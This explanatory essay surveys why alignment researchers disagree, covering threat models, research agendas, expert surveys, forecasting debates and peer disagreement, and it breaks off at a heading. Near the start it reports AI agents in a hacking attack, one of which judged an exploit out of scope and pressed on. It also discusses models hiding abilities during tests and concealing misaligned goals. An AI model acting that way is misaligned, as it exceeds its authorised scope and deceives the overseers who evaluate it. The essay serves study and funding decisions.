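# How funders and newcomers should respond to persistent disagreement among alignment researchers

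## What alignment researchers disagree about and who must act on it

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, including when the systems are very capable. Alignment researchers disagree about how an advanced system might cause a disaster, how likely that is, and which research would prevent it. Years of argument have not settled these questions, but foundations that fund the research and graduates about to join it still have to act.

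In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) took part in a hacking attack involving the companies OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, classed the episode as misalignment, as Großmann (2026) recounts in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the exploit lay "outside intended scope", that the task was impossible otherwise and that its peers were doing the same, and it carried on. Few alignment researchers would defend that behaviour, but they disagree about what they can infer from it about much more capable systems.

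Some of the confusion comes from the word "alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals called alignment: reliably performing the tasks people set, avoiding harmful social trends, and avoiding a takeover by AI systems with goals of their own. These ideals can conflict. For example, training a chatbot to make fewer false statements reduces misinformation, but a researcher worried about takeover may object that this also makes the system more competent and so better at deceiving its overseers. The disputes discussed below are mostly about very capable systems and catastrophe.

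A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI would cause a catastrophe. A research agenda is a line of research with a stated account of how its success would reduce a risk. An agenda is worth funding only if some threat model it addresses is roughly right, so people who disagree about the dangers soon disagree about which agendas to fund.

### Four threat models

- In a takeover by misaligned AI, developers build systems whose goals conflict with human intentions, and the systems conceal this until nobody can stop them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts think such a loss of control could end in human extinction, while others find catastrophes of this kind implausible.
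- A seizure of power by people using AI could begin with a head of state or company executive who replaces staff able to refuse orders with AI systems loyal to one person. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes two further routes: systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to superhuman skill in areas such as weapons design and cyber offence.
- In the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI displaces human workers and decision-makers bit by bit, without a coup or a sudden jump in capability. Economies and states have served people partly because they needed people's labour, and once that need goes, so does much of the pressure to serve them.
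- Misuse means that someone uses an AI system to do great harm, for instance with a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the work of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that users can consistently get round the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical skills.

Nobody has to pick just one of these accounts. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, listed autonomy risks, misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power among his main concerns, Gizmodo reported. The gradual account is fairly new and has drawn criticism, including in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026).

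For a funder, the important difference between these threats is how much successful alignment would help. It would be most of the remedy for AI takeover, but it might do nothing to prevent a coup and could even make one easier, since a would-be dictator needs an obedient AI workforce. Forethought holds that the risk of a coup exists whether or not alignment succeeds. Kulveit and colleagues likewise argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, and add that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Researchers who agree that a technique works can therefore still disagree about whether it makes anyone safer.

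### The main research agendas

In its third annual review of technical AI safety, Arb Research sorted some 800 links into dozens of agendas and gave most of them a "theory of change", an account of how success would help. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the review is more useful for finding agendas than for judging them. Five broad groups are enough for a newcomer to start with, though the review largely leaves out the fifth.

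Some researchers want to use AI models to oversee other models because they worry that AI systems will do work too fast or too difficult for people to check. In one version, debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Its proponents are betting, in Arb Research's summary, that true claims are in the long run easier to argue for compellingly than false ones. In another version, a weaker model supervises a stronger one, and researchers look for the point at which this supervision fails. The agenda appeals to people who fear takeover but expect dangerous systems to resemble today's closely enough for better supervision to shape them. The Singapore Consensus reports that leading developers are already making increasing use of AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, and that human operators may struggle to verify the resulting system of oversight.

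Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. It appeals most to people who expect a misaligned system to behave well until it no longer has to, because such a system's outputs would give little warning. The agenda has changed a good deal in a year. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team has made a similar shift, towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes reading their written reasoning a weaker safeguard. A funder who formed a view of interpretability in 2024 was therefore judging a rather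 different agenda.

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents, try to define precisely what an agent is, what it means to optimise for something, and what it would take for an agent to be aligned, whatever it is made of. They hope to prove which designs cannot be safe and eventually to find one that stays safe even as it modifies itself. This work makes most sense to people who expect takeover to come from systems so different from today's that experiments on current systems teach little. However, the theory may be developed too late to help, or may describe systems that nobody builds.

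Evaluations test whether a model has a dangerous ability or tendency. They don't fix the danger, but they help developers and governments recognize when it has arrived, which is useful under nearly every threat model, especially misuse. Their weakness is that a model may detect the test and understate what it can do, so the Singapore Consensus gives priority to evaluations that still work in that case.

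Governance covers laws, company rules and proposals to slow or stop development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long been pessimistic about alignment, argued in 2026 that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone solves alignment. This position follows fairly directly from a high estimate of takeover risk and a low opinion of the technical agendas. Großmann, who quotes the passage, objects that alignment can't be solved once and for all. He points to proofs that no general procedure can certify the alignment of every sufficiently expressive system, and argues that well-aligned systems could still do harm together. He grants that the proofs concern worst cases and leave room for narrower guarantees. He concludes that technical work should complement political and institutional controls, and that the work will never be finished.

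Set against the four threat models, the agendas line up roughly like this:

| Agenda | Takeover by misaligned AI | Seizure of power by people | Gradual loss of influence | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight by other models | Main purpose | Some help, unless the plotters control the overseer | Little | Some help in spotting harmful requests |
| Interpretability | Main purpose | Could help find secret loyalties | Little | Some help in monitoring |
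| Theory of agents | Main purpose | Little | Little, unless it extends to institutions | Little |
| Evaluations | Early warning | Early warning of coup-enabling skills | Could track the loss | Central |
| Governance and slowing down | Buys time | Central | Central | Central |

Views grouped in the same cell can also conflict. Someone who fears takeover might want a government to centralise AI development in a single, carefully guarded project. Forethought advises against this unless other risks make it necessary, because a coup would be easiest with a single project.

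### Facts, values and what to do

Oversight, interpretability and agent theory all aim mainly to prevent takeover, but their supporters disagree about what the dangerous systems will be like. An older forum essay, *Disagreements about Alignment*, identified what is probably still the main crux (a question whose answer would change a disputant's mind), which is how much experiments on present systems reveal about far more capable ones. The essay placed researchers on a spectrum. The most optimistic think that aligning today's models is good evidence that the same methods will work later. The most pessimistic think it is no evidence at all, and that ordinary science cannot settle the matter in time, because the decisive experiment would be aligning a far more capable system, which everybody wants to get right on the first attempt.

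Newer results have not resolved that disagreement. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery of the user. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. An optimist and a pessimist can both accept these results and still disagree about what they show. The optimist can count them as direct progress on alignment, while the pessimist will reply that all ten failures came with benchmarks to measure them, and that the failure she fears would not show up on a benchmark.

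This is a disagreement about facts, even if no one can check them yet. Jha and colleagues think much of the wider disagreement over takeover is also about facts. They reason that almost nobody wants a takeover, so people who give it low priority must find it implausible. That inference is a little hasty, because a person might grant that takeover is possible and still rank it low. She might give more weight to people whom AI harms today, which is a matter of values, or think that no available research would help, which is another matter of fact.

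Experts also disagree about both facts and values. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, disagreement about who is vulnerable to which risk was largely factual, so better data could in principle reduce it. More data would not reduce the disagreement about who should bear responsibility, which was largely about values. Experts disagreed more about the severity of risks that have no historical base rates, such as misalignment and concentrated power. The study did not ask whether anything could be done about each risk, so funders cannot decide what to fund from its ranking of dangers alone.

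The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) separates belief-disagreement, over whether a claim is true, from action-disagreement, over whether to do something. A person can believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgment, but can only do or not do an action. In the entry's example, a doctor named Laksha must choose between surgery and continued medication for a patient. Her colleagues lean different ways, but all agree that it is a close call. Laksha should suspend judgment about which treatment is better, but she cannot suspend treatment in the same way. If she investigates for days, the patient goes those days without surgery, and she has in effect chosen.

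If a foundation waits for researchers to agree before funding interpretability, interpretability gets nothing from it this year, just as if the trustees had judged the agenda worthless. Holding the money back may still be right, since it will be there next year and the evidence may be better. But some research will go undone in the meantime, and the trustees have to weigh that loss against what they expect to learn.

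More encouragingly, people with different threat models can sometimes back the same project. Jha and colleagues mention filtering training data and independently testing models as work that several camps can value. Conversely, two trustees might share every credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1) and still vote differently because one thinks an agenda already has all the money it can use.

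### Who has to act

How people should respond to disagreement depends on their position. A researcher in the dispute already holds a view, usually built on years of her own work, and has to ask whether she should change it because able colleagues disagree. Most of the philosophy of disagreement is about people in her position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy frames its central question for someone who has a belief and then discovers that others reject it.

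A funder often has no such belief to revise. She hears from several researchers who contradict one another, may be unable to check their arguments, and must decide whom to trust before deciding what to fund. But she can support more than one agenda at once and change the mix later.

The newcomer also starts outside the dispute but will soon be in it. His main resource is his own time, which he cannot spread as thinly as a foundation spreads grants, and his first project will shape which arguments he hears and which skills he acquires. *Disagreements about Alignment*, written by someone who was then trying to form their own views, complains that newcomers had to trawl through comment threads to find the best arguments about an agenda's foundations, and might settle for journals where that debate was much less prominent. One person can hold two of these positions, as when a researcher advises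 a foundation on grants in her own field.

Suppose a foundation has $10 million to give to alignment research, and a graduate is choosing a first project. Both are considering the same three agendas: oversight of models by other models, interpretability, and the theory of agents. Both think there is a 50% chance that oversight is the agenda that will matter, a 30% chance that interpretability is, and a 20% chance that agent theory is.

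The numbers add up to 1, so the case assumes that exactly one of the three agendas will matter. In reality two might, or none, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple. Both parties have the same credences, so any difference in what they ought to do must come from their positions rather than their opinions. If the graduate picks oversight, there is by his own estimate an even chance that his agenda will not matter. The foundation can divide its money among all three, though whether it should depends on how quickly additional money stops helping each one.

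## How large the disagreement is and whether debate reduces it

The foundation and the graduate at the end of the last section started with credences of 50%, 30% and 20%. Real funders and newcomers usually get such numbers by asking people, and the answers depend heavily on whom they ask. People who work on AI risk disagree a good deal with one another, and far more with outsiders, including professional forecasters and most machine-learning researchers. Surveys give some idea of how large both disagreements are, and two projects tried to reduce the larger one by having the two sides debate.

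### Among people who work on AI risk

In February 2026, AI safety and existential risk leaders and researchers who were about to attend a small summit estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Fifty-nine of them let the organisers publish their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and nine were 70% or more. Nearly everyone there already took the danger seriously, so the spread among all AI researchers would probably be wider.

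Part of this spread arises because the question did not specify a cause and respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not even make the future bad. Another counted only futures in which few or none of our values survive. Two advisers who say 10% and 50% may be predicting different events, so a funder should check what each means before concluding that they disagree.

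Timelines explain little of the remaining disagreement. The attendees also estimated when there would be an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Their median date was 2033. People with earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates.

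Timelines mattered more to attendees' views on resources. Attendees rated whether their community should put more or fewer resources into addressing each danger, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). For takeover by misaligned AI, the average was −0.14, close to no change, but people who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. For seizure of power by people using AI, the average was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more. When attendees could name up to three fields that deserved significantly more resources, only 15% named technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14, well behind advocacy and policy.

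These answers are about where additional funding should go, which is what a foundation needs to know. An attendee could think technical research is essential and still leave it off her list because it already gets plenty of money. However, the rating scale was ambiguous. Some attendees may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one danger means less for another, while others may have assumed a growing one. This ambiguity alone could explain the slightly negative average for misalignment.

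Safety researchers were already split over AI takeover a few years earlier. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reported interviews with 17 of them, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted some version of the takeover story and two rejected it. One of the two, Alex Turner, argued that language models had proved able to interpret short requests as people intended, so the old picture of an AI that takes requests too literally no longer fitted. He thought that if an AI did take over, it would be because a human had asked it to. Nora Belrose put the probability of takeover at around 1% and that of permanent, extreme inequality at around 5%.

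Interpretability was the most popular research direction in those interviews, with six people for it and two against, but its supporters wanted different things from it. Neel Nanda described it as "big if true", while Evan Hubinger considered it the only way to rule out deception completely. The interviewees also disagreed about the field's mistakes. Some complained of too much theory, others of campaigning for a pause or of having ignored policy for years. McLean's counts are minimums, since not every subject came up in every conversation. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, so the most pessimistic camp is missing.

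Insiders agree on some questions about narrow research topics and are sharply divided on others. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Only 53 did so, each rating about five areas within a field they knew. The sample mixes alignment researchers with specialists in security and mainstream machine learning. Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance (whether solving its problems would significantly reduce the risk of harms above 100 deaths or $10 billion) and tractability (whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress).

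The variance of the ratings measures how much the raters disagreed. It is 0 if everyone gives the same score, and about 4 if half the raters give a 1 and the other half give a 5. The table shows some of the areas with the most and the least agreement. The last column is the average of the variances for importance and tractability.

| Research area | Raters | Mean importance | Mean tractability | Variance |
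|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 16 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 0.29 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 7–8 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 0.44 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 0.47 |
| Foundations of interpretability | 7–8 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 1.92 |
| Analysis of a model's internal features and circuits | 6–7 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 2.56 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 2.80 |

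Raters agreed that checking and applying interpretability methods is worthwhile, but they were far apart on whether it is worth taking models apart to see how they work. A newcomer who hears that experts are divided about interpretability should ask which kind. Agent theory ranked low. Of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank, embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, came 59th and decision theory came 53rd. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a two-year test penalises slow work, so a supporter of agent theory could accept these scores and still think the agenda is worth pursuing.

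Each score is based on very few ratings. The top-ranked area, forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow, had three ratings for importance. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank at all, including methods for limiting concentration of power, so the survey doesn't help with the danger that summit attendees most wanted to spend more on. The raters also chose their own fields, and because they were anonymous, nobody can check whether they favoured their own work. This makes their agreement less convincing, but their disagreement is harder to dismiss because people who know a field are unlikely to be split over it out of simple ignorance.

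### Between safety researchers and other AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those invited. Their answers formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the second see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control. They expect it to develop drives towards self-preservation and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field counted correlations as low as 0.25 when forming the clusters, so many respondents must hold a mixture of these beliefs.

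Views differ widely between professions. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the statement that we can always turn off badly behaved AIs, against 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many of the people who find the warnings exaggerated still take the subject seriously.

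Only 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came through the fellowship that funded the survey. The published percentages and averages are consistent with there being only seven or eight safety researchers in the sample. This makes the survey weak evidence about what safety researchers believe, though it is still good evidence about how academics and engineers differ.

Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of the respondents, 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. People who knew the concept were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Causation may also run the other way, since someone who finds the subject unconvincing has little reason to read about it.

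If ignorance were the main cause of the disagreement, reading should reduce it. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts: three warnings about dangerous technology and, for comparison, a magazine article about AI misuse that avoided existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and an alarming scenario had much the same effect as the magazine article. But the reading took about five minutes and only 87 people reached that stage, so the result is weak evidence of what weeks of serious argument would do.

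### What happened when the two sides argued

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, tested prolonged debate in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar and the institute, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 89 experts, many of whom worked on subjects other than AI. The organisers rewarded good arguments as well as accuracy. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts gave AI a much higher chance of causing extinction than the superforecasters did, and that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's view. On the short-range questions that have since resolved, which covered several kinds of risk,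 the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

In July 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that the tournament might have been a poor test, because many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and had a dozen other questions to discuss. The institute had already run a follow-up in April and May 2023 that addresses much of this criticism. It was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* (2025).

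This time 22 people debated only AI risk. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. Over eight weeks they read, forecast, wrote to each other and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant 31. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

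The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics had little to do with even the modest fall in the concerned group's median. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. In odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), the two groups' final medians are about 200-fold apart. The middle half of the summit attendees' estimates, from 14% to 50%, spans a factor of six in odds.

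Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lack of movement. One was that participants had not engaged properly or had not understood each other. The long hours they spent and how well each group could summarise the other's arguments are evidence against this. But they may have understood each other less well than it seemed. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's position left out that group's leading point, that survival requires many things to go right.

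The two groups may also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, the disagreement should shrink as the years pass, and a funder could wait. To test this, the participants looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Each person estimated the probability that a candidate question would resolve yes, then estimated the probability of catastrophe given a yes and given a no. The researchers used these numbers to calculate the question's value of information, which is how much learning the answer would change that person's belief on average.

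In one illustration, a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% finds a question that has a 20% chance of being answered yes. A yes would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average of the two must still be 25%, because if she expected her estimate to fall on average, it should already be lower. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all her uncertainty. This question removes about 5% of it, as measured by entropy, the standard mathematical measure of uncertainty. At least half of the participants in each group had a question that was at least 5% to 10% as informative as the oracle.

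The researchers also calculated each question's value of discrimination, which is how much its answer would narrow or widen the gap between the two sides on average, because a question can inform both sides without bringing them together. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find, before 2030, that AI systems could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the forecasts implied that the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or by about 5%.

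Arithmetic partly explains why eight weeks of searching produced nothing better. If two people agree on how likely the answer to a question is to be yes, they cannot expect the answer to bring them closer, since each one's average future estimate equals the present one. They can expect to converge only if they disagree about what the answer will be. Suppose a worried researcher whose estimate is 25% thinks a yes is 80% likely, and would move to 28% after a yes and 13% after a no. A sceptic whose estimate is 1% thinks a yes is 20% likely, and would move to 3.4% after a yes and 0.4% after a no. They are now 24 points apart. A yes would leave them 24.6 points apart, and a no 12.6. The researcher thinks a no is unlikely, so she expects an average gap of about 22 points, while the sceptic expects 15. Both expect the gap to narrow because each thinks the other will do most of the moving.

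The two groups also cared about different questions. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Favourite subjects of public debate, such as AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, were weak cruxes for both. A funder who pays for an experiment to settle an argument between two advisers should therefore ask each of them beforehand what result would change their mind, and by how much. Otherwise the experiment may change only one adviser's mind.

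Differences in long-range expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100 (the median was 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the concerned group's median prediction for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. So the sceptics are not especially optimistic about AI, and one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

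The two camps nearly agreed on the thousand-year question, but it covered more time and also more outcomes, such as the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being. The published medians do not show how much of the convergence came from each change. They offer little reassurance to a foundation that cares only about this century, but a foundation that would fund safety work at a 1% risk might not need the two camps to agree on a number.

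The remaining explanation was that the two groups see the world differently, well beyond questions about AI. The evidence for that is best weighed alongside the other possible reasons the disagreement persists.

Opponents who collaborate often fail to agree. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies together and had new data. The AI participants had to argue about events decades away, so more agreement among them would have been surprising.

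The collaboration has other limits. Its participants took part because they disagreed strongly, and such people may be the hardest to persuade. It also compared people worried about AI with people who mostly are not. Two alignment researchers with rival agendas share much more background, and experiments could test some of their differences within a year or two. They might converge where these groups did not, although alignment researchers still disagree about what today's models reveal about future ones, which is a reason for doubt.

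### Whether events do better

The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects forecasts about AI from experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists predicted how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

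The gap between the two groups narrowed from 0.36 points to 0.17 without an organised debate. In the nine months between the two measurements, much of the progress in AI was faster than the panel had predicted. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a hard coding test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that a new OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That result was based on only 15 problems, of which the model solved five, but it gave forecasters who had expected it to take five years some reason to reconsider.

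This is weaker evidence than it first appears. The scale measures how important AI will be, and a person could move from 7 to 9 on it without becoming more worried about catastrophe. There was no comparison group, so the rise may have causes other than the news. Most people also moved little, with 74% staying within one point of their earlier answer, 15% rising by more than a point, and 11% falling by more than a point. The group averages converged, but many individuals moved in opposite directions over the same nine months.

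Still, it fits with what the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said about themselves. They did not find theoretical arguments persuasive, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. The concerned group said that years of progress without such abilities would reassure them. Evaluations and demonstrations are therefore a more promising way for funders to reduce disagreement than another round of debate, though they may not be the best way to reduce the risk.

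Large disagreements also remain. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if so, expected it around 2050. The summit attendees' median was 2033, even though their definition included physical work, which made it harder to satisfy in that respect.

### Why people stay apart

The collaboration's sceptics and concerned participants started with different assumptions about how the world changes. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, so they considered the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely from the start. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals of most continents, when more intelligent humans arrived. Neither starting point is foolish, and evidence about current AI systems doesn't settle which is right. Two people with such different assumptions can each respond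 sensibly to the same facts and still disagree for a long time.

These look like differences over facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which used several language models to analyze the reasoning in debates about two forms of AI risk, found no significant disagreement over moral values in either. It traced the disputes to different views of how limited human rationality is. Someone who expects people and institutions to notice danger and respond sensibly will find most threat models less plausible, whatever they think about AI itself. Rosenberg and colleagues also list how adequately society will respond among the main drivers of disagreement in their study.

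The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for forecasting. The sceptics have a point, because if an argument has six steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, there is only a 26% chance that all six hold. But the concerned participants apply the same calculation to survival, which they think requires many things to go right. Which side needs the long argument therefore depends on which outcome is treated as the default.

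One reader of the institute's summary suggested that people who predict a break with the past will always need longer arguments, because sceptics can point to history, so the difference may reflect their position more than their temperament. Another replied that this doesn't make the long arguments any more reliable, and that their failure to raise proven forecasters' estimates even to 1% is strong evidence against them. That reply is probably too strong, since the tournament's superforecasters, like its experts, underestimated short-term AI progress. Still, it leaves anyone who asks a funder to act on theory alone with more to prove.

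Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for the tournament's result. They reason that participants would have moved towards each other if they had sifted the evidence methodically, but not if they were looking for confirmation, especially on questions so long-range that they would never be shown to be wrong. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, and someone who thinks others already agree has less reason to reconsider. These findings concern only the believers, though sceptics are just as unlikely to be confronted with the outcome of their forecasts for 2100.

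Finally, colleagues influence each other's views. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that when people whose judgment you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something. It could also be conformity, and the study could not separate the two. An established researcher can at least remember what she thought before she joined her group, but a newcomer often has no earlier views to remember, because he forms his first ones among the colleagues he happens to choose. Newcomers should therefore write down their own estimates, with their reasons, before joining a group.

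## What an epistemic peer is and how to recognise one

An epistemic peer is, roughly, someone as likely as you to be right about the question in dispute. When a newcomer's estimate differs from someone else's, how far the newcomer should move towards the other estimate depends largely on which of them is more likely to be right. Philosophers define the term more precisely in different ways, and two people can be peers on one definition but not on another.

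### Rival definitions

In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) counts people as peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. He accepts that no two people would qualify under a strict enough standard of equality. But he compares peerhood to height, where two people count as equally tall if the difference is too small to matter for the purpose at hand. Even by this looser standard, few alignment researchers with rival agendas are peers, because a theorist and an engineer who trains large models have usually spent years on different evidence.

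In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bryan Frances and Jonathan Matheson describe a looser definition, under which two people are likelihood peers if they are about equally likely to judge a claim correctly. Ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and bias all affect that likelihood, as do other factors, and an advantage in one can make up for a weakness in another. The engineer may have read much less theory than the theorist and still be as likely to be right about whether a training method will work.

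Frances and Matheson also define a conditional peer. Suppose you have formed a belief but don't yet know what another person thinks. She is your conditional peer if you think she would be as likely as you to be right if the two of you turned out to disagree. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) defines peerhood in much the same way, except that you must judge the other person before thinking the question through, or while setting aside your own reasoning about it.

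Frances and Matheson use two cases to show that a likelihood peer need not be a conditional peer. In one, a man is confident that global warming is happening. He considers Taylor a likelihood peer, someone as likely as he is to judge the matter correctly, because she knows and respects the expert consensus as much as he does. But he does not consider her a conditional peer, because he says that if he learned she denied global warming, he would think there was a 95% chance that he was right and she was wrong.

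In the other case, Janice and Danny have done mathematics homework together for years. When their answers differed, each was right 40% of the time, and both were wrong the other 20%. They now get different answers to a new problem, and neither has had more time or less sleep than usual. Danny should think Janice's answer as likely to be right as his own, so she is his peer in both senses.

The global-warming case works only because "equally likely" is approximate. If the man expects a 1% chance that Taylor will disagree, and thinks he would be right in 95% of such cases, then he expects to be right only 0.9 percentage points more often than she is overall, which it is natural to call equal. Alignment researchers disagree much more often. If two of them disagreed on 40% of yes-or-no questions and one was right in 95% of those cases, she would be right 36 points more often overall, and nobody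 would call them equals. So a researcher who thinks a frequent opponent is about as reliable as she is should expect him to be right in about half of their disagreements.

### Superiors, inferiors and unknowns

Someone more likely than you to be right is your epistemic superior on the question, and someone less likely is your inferior. In *Epistemology of Disagreement and the Moral Non-Conformist*, Sherman illustrates how much this rating matters with averages weighted by reliability. If your credence in a claim is 0.6 and your friend's is 0.3, you end up at 0.45 if she is your peer. You end up at 0.40 if she is twice as likely as you to be right, and at 0.57 if you are nine times as likely as she is. Elga warns that his own view does not always amount to averaging, but the numbers are a useful rough guide. Moving the friend from peer to clear superior changes the result by only five percentage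 points, so an approximate rating is often good enough.

Often you have little basis for rating the other person at all. Frances and Matheson give the example of a neighbour who disagrees with you about whether property taxes will rise, when you have no idea how closely she follows local politics. They think you should probably respond as you would to a peer. They compare this to not knowing which of two people is heavier, which for most practical decisions is no different from knowing that they weigh the same.

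Whether someone is your peer also depends on the question. Kelly notes that a person's objectivity can vary between domains, and Elga notes that you might regard a friend as your peer in arithmetic but not on euthanasia. In alignment, an engineer may be more reliable than a theorist on how training changes a model's behaviour but less reliable on how governments would react to an accident. A probability of catastrophe by 2100 depends on both questions and many others, so it makes little sense for a funder to ask which adviser is more reliable "on AI risk".

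How much weight someone's judgment deserves also depends on the circumstances. In one of Elga's examples, you know that your friend can't think clearly in hot weather, and you would be 80% confident that she was the mistaken one if you disagreed on a hot day. When you do disagree on a hot day, you should use that figure instead of your general opinion of her. Similarly, a funder can give an adviser's judgment of his own agenda less weight than his judgment of an agenda in which he has no stake.

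### Ann, Beth and clusters of belief

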